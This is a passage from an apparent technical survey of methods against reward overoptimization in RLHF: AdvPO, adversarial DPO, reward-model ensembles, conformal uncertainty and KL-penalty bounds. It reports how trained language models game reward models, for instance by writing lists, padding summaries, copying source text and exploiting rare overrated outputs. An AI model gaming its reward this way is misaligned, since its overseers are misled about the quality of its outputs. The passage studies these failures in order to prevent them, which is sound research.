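Suppose, for example, that the data contain thousands of comparisons between A and B but only one between A and C. People prefer A to C 75 per cent of the time, so C's true reward is 1.1 lower than A's. One time in four, C wins its only comparison, and maximum likelihood then gives it the highest score the model allows. If A is the best response, the expected loss is at least 0.27, however many comparisons there are between A and B. A pessimistic policy avoids C because the ellipsoid is wide in C's direction.

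Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, turned this idea into a training method called AdvPO. They build a matrix M by adding eeᵀ over all responses in the preference data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The uncertainty of one response is b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), where b is the radius. For a whole policy, the penalty is

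b√(gᵀM⁻¹g),

where g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. This is the earlier penalty for linear features, with g in place of the discounted feature totals.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their objective is less conservative than penalising each response for its own uncertainty. Without reference responses, this follows from the triangle inequality, by which the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms. In the two-prompt example, one uncertain feature raises the gain on one prompt by up to 0.4 and lowers it on the other by the same amount. These errors cancel when the policy makes both changes, so their penalty is zero. A penalty per response would subtract 0.4 from each expected gain of 0.2.

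The average embedding must be computed from many responses. If an implementation estimates g from a single response and uses no reference, the formula reduces to the per-response penalty. State entropy similarly loses its effect when each estimate uses a single run.

The matrix M is also less suitable for preference data than Zhu and colleagues' Σ. If both responses in every training pair have the same length, the comparisons contain no information about the value of length, and Σ correctly leaves that weight unconstrained. M still grows with every pair, so its ellipsoid becomes narrow in the length direction even though the data don't cover it.

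In a synthetic test, Zhang and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy. Their uncertainty measure rose as the proxy reward pulled away from the gold reward. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, especially on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They then trained on real preferences and compared responses in pairs, using GPT-4 together with human labelling because GPT-4's choices depended on the order of the answers. The table gives AdvPO's wins and losses in per cent, and the rest were ties:

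| Opponent | Dialogue (Anthropic HH) | Summaries (TL;DR) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75.0 to 18.0 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 to 25.0 | 55.0 to 39.0 |
| Same uncertainty, penalty per response | 36.0 to 24.5 | 67.0 to 30.0 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 to 30.5 | 74.0 to 17.0 |

The opponent in the third row had no reference responses, so that result can't be attributed to coupling alone. The last row shows how much reference responses contribute on TL;DR. Comparing the third opponent with AdvPO without references would isolate the effect of the coupled set, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison. The second row is the clearest evidence for robustness because both sides used the same references.

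### An adversary that has to fit the data

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, do without a radius. Their adversary may choose any reward model R but pays L(R), the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons under R. The policy π maximises the minimum over R of

L(R) + η (E[R(s, a) − R(s, b)] − τ KL(π‖π_ref)),

where a comes from π, b comes from a baseline policy, and η sets the strength of the adversary. The problem then simplifies in four steps.

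1. Under mild regularity conditions, the maximum and minimum can change places.
2. For a fixed R, the best policy is π_R(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) e^(R(s,a)/τ)/Z(s), where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Its expected reward minus the KL penalty is τ log Z(s).
3. Solving for the reward gives R(s, b) = τ log[π_R(b | s)/π_ref(b | s)] + τ log Z(s). Subtracting this baseline reward cancels the Z terms.
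4. Choosing R now amounts to choosing π_R, so the developer can minimise L − ητ E[log π(b | s)] over policies directly.

The first term is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The second is the supervised loss for imitating the baseline responses. A developer who adds the second term to the DPO loss is therefore already training against an adversarial reward model.

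Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain a single comparison, in which a beats b. DPO drives the probability of b to zero but does not constrain c, so a policy that chooses a and c equally often minimises the loss. Also training the policy to imitate a rules out this solution.

With N comparisons, the policy provably falls short of any competitor by at most order C²/√N, where C measures how well the data cover the competitor's responses. In experiments that followed the training of two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr chat models, the combined loss did better than DPO alone on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. The guarantee is weak for a policy whose responses differ greatly from the data, so the method protects best when the data already contain good answers.

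### When every reward model makes the same mistake

An uncertainty set gives no guarantee if it excludes the true reward, and sets built from ensembles are especially prone to this. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one into five reward models per task. For each task, the 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, but they disagreed once the policy moved away from the data. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different best responses from a set of 16 more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue.

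This diversity helped. With 3-billion-parameter reward models on TL;DR, best-of-n sampling beat the starting policy in 90 per cent of cases using a five-member ensemble whose members differed in pretraining, compared with 87.3 per cent when they differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3 per cent for a single model. Taking the minimum of the members' scores was generally worse than other ways of combining them, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. A larger reward model trained on the same data scored the outputs, and evaluation with a separate language model showed more reward hacking.

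Eisenstein and colleagues also found five hacks that no ensemble prevented. In dialogue, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50 per cent, from about 8 per cent in both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the source. Models trained for factual consistency wrote short summaries with few numbers. Every member of the ensemble gave these outputs high scores, so any mixture of the members does too, and neither taking the minimum nor penalising variance prevents these hacks.

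If each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the error of a five-model mean still has a standard deviation of about 0.92. The typical spread between the models, however, is only 0.45. Adding models makes the estimate of the spread more precise, but the spread still does not measure the error they share.

This may also explain why Coste and colleagues got better results. Their label noise was random, and different training runs can fit random noise differently, whereas annotators who consistently prefer long answers leave the same bias in every model trained on their labels.

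One option is to make the reward models in the ensemble more diverse. Pretraining them differently does this but is expensive, and Yan and colleagues propose adding reward models trained on other datasets and scores from commercial language models. Another option is to let uncertainty grow with distance from the data, as confidence ellipsoids do. If a policy writes lists six times as often as they appear in the data, its average features move away from the data, so uncertainty grows even if all the reward models score it highly. But a confidence ellipsoid covers only the error from having a finite number of comparisons. It shrinks as labels accumulate, so if the annotators are biased, it converges on the wrong reward. Eisenstein and colleagues add that such sets ignore uncertainty in the features learned in pretraining.

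A third response is to calibrate reward uncertainty better. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) puts an interval around each reward and uses the interval's width in the policy update. It adjusts the width on held-out data by conformal prediction, a method that makes intervals contain the correct value with a chosen frequency. The usual conformal guarantee requires new data to resemble the held-out data, but policy training tends to move the model's outputs away from that data. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model and finds that the best one depends on the case. It excludes policy training by design, so its rankings don't show which method prevents the most reward hacking.

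### What a KL penalty guarantees

A KL penalty to the starting model is itself protection against a set of reward errors, as Brekelmans and colleagues showed. The same duality gives a bound for any true reward R:

E_π[R0 − R] ≤ τ KL(π‖π_ref) + τ log E_ref[e^((R0 − R)/τ)].

The left side is the amount by which the reward model overrates the trained policy. The last term depends only on errors in responses from the starting model. If these errors are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, choosing the best τ in the bound gives

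E_π[R0 − R] ≤ σ√(2 KL(π‖π_ref)).

Best-of-n sampling with 12,500 responses has a KL divergence of about 8.4, so the policy's reward can be too high by at most 4.1σ. The bound is nearly tight, because if the scores consisted entirely of error, the highest of 12,500 would be about 3.9σ too high on average.

The guarantee fails when large errors are more common than under a Gaussian distribution. Suppose the starting model produces a garbled response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 100. A policy that produces it 1 per cent of the time raises its average score by 1, at a KL divergence of only 0.08, which gives a penalty of 0.008 when τ = 0.1.

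Even when the true reward lies in the KL set, the trained policy may be worse than the starting model. The penalty gives a lower bound on the policy's true return, but the set also contains rewards under which the starting model has a higher return. Guaranteeing an improvement requires an assumption about how well the proxy tracks the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* assumes that the correlation between the two rewards is known on the starting policy's behaviour. It derives a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which is much more sensitive to rare responses than KL. For the garbled response, the χ² divergence is about 100.

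A KL penalty also discourages good and bad departures from the starting model alike. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a policy should move away from that model where the improvement is certain, and they found that better reward models and KL penalties complement each other. In Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2 to stop the gold score from falling, which considerably lowered the final score. With the minimum or the variance penalty over five reward models, a weight of 0.01 was enough and caused no notable loss in the final score.
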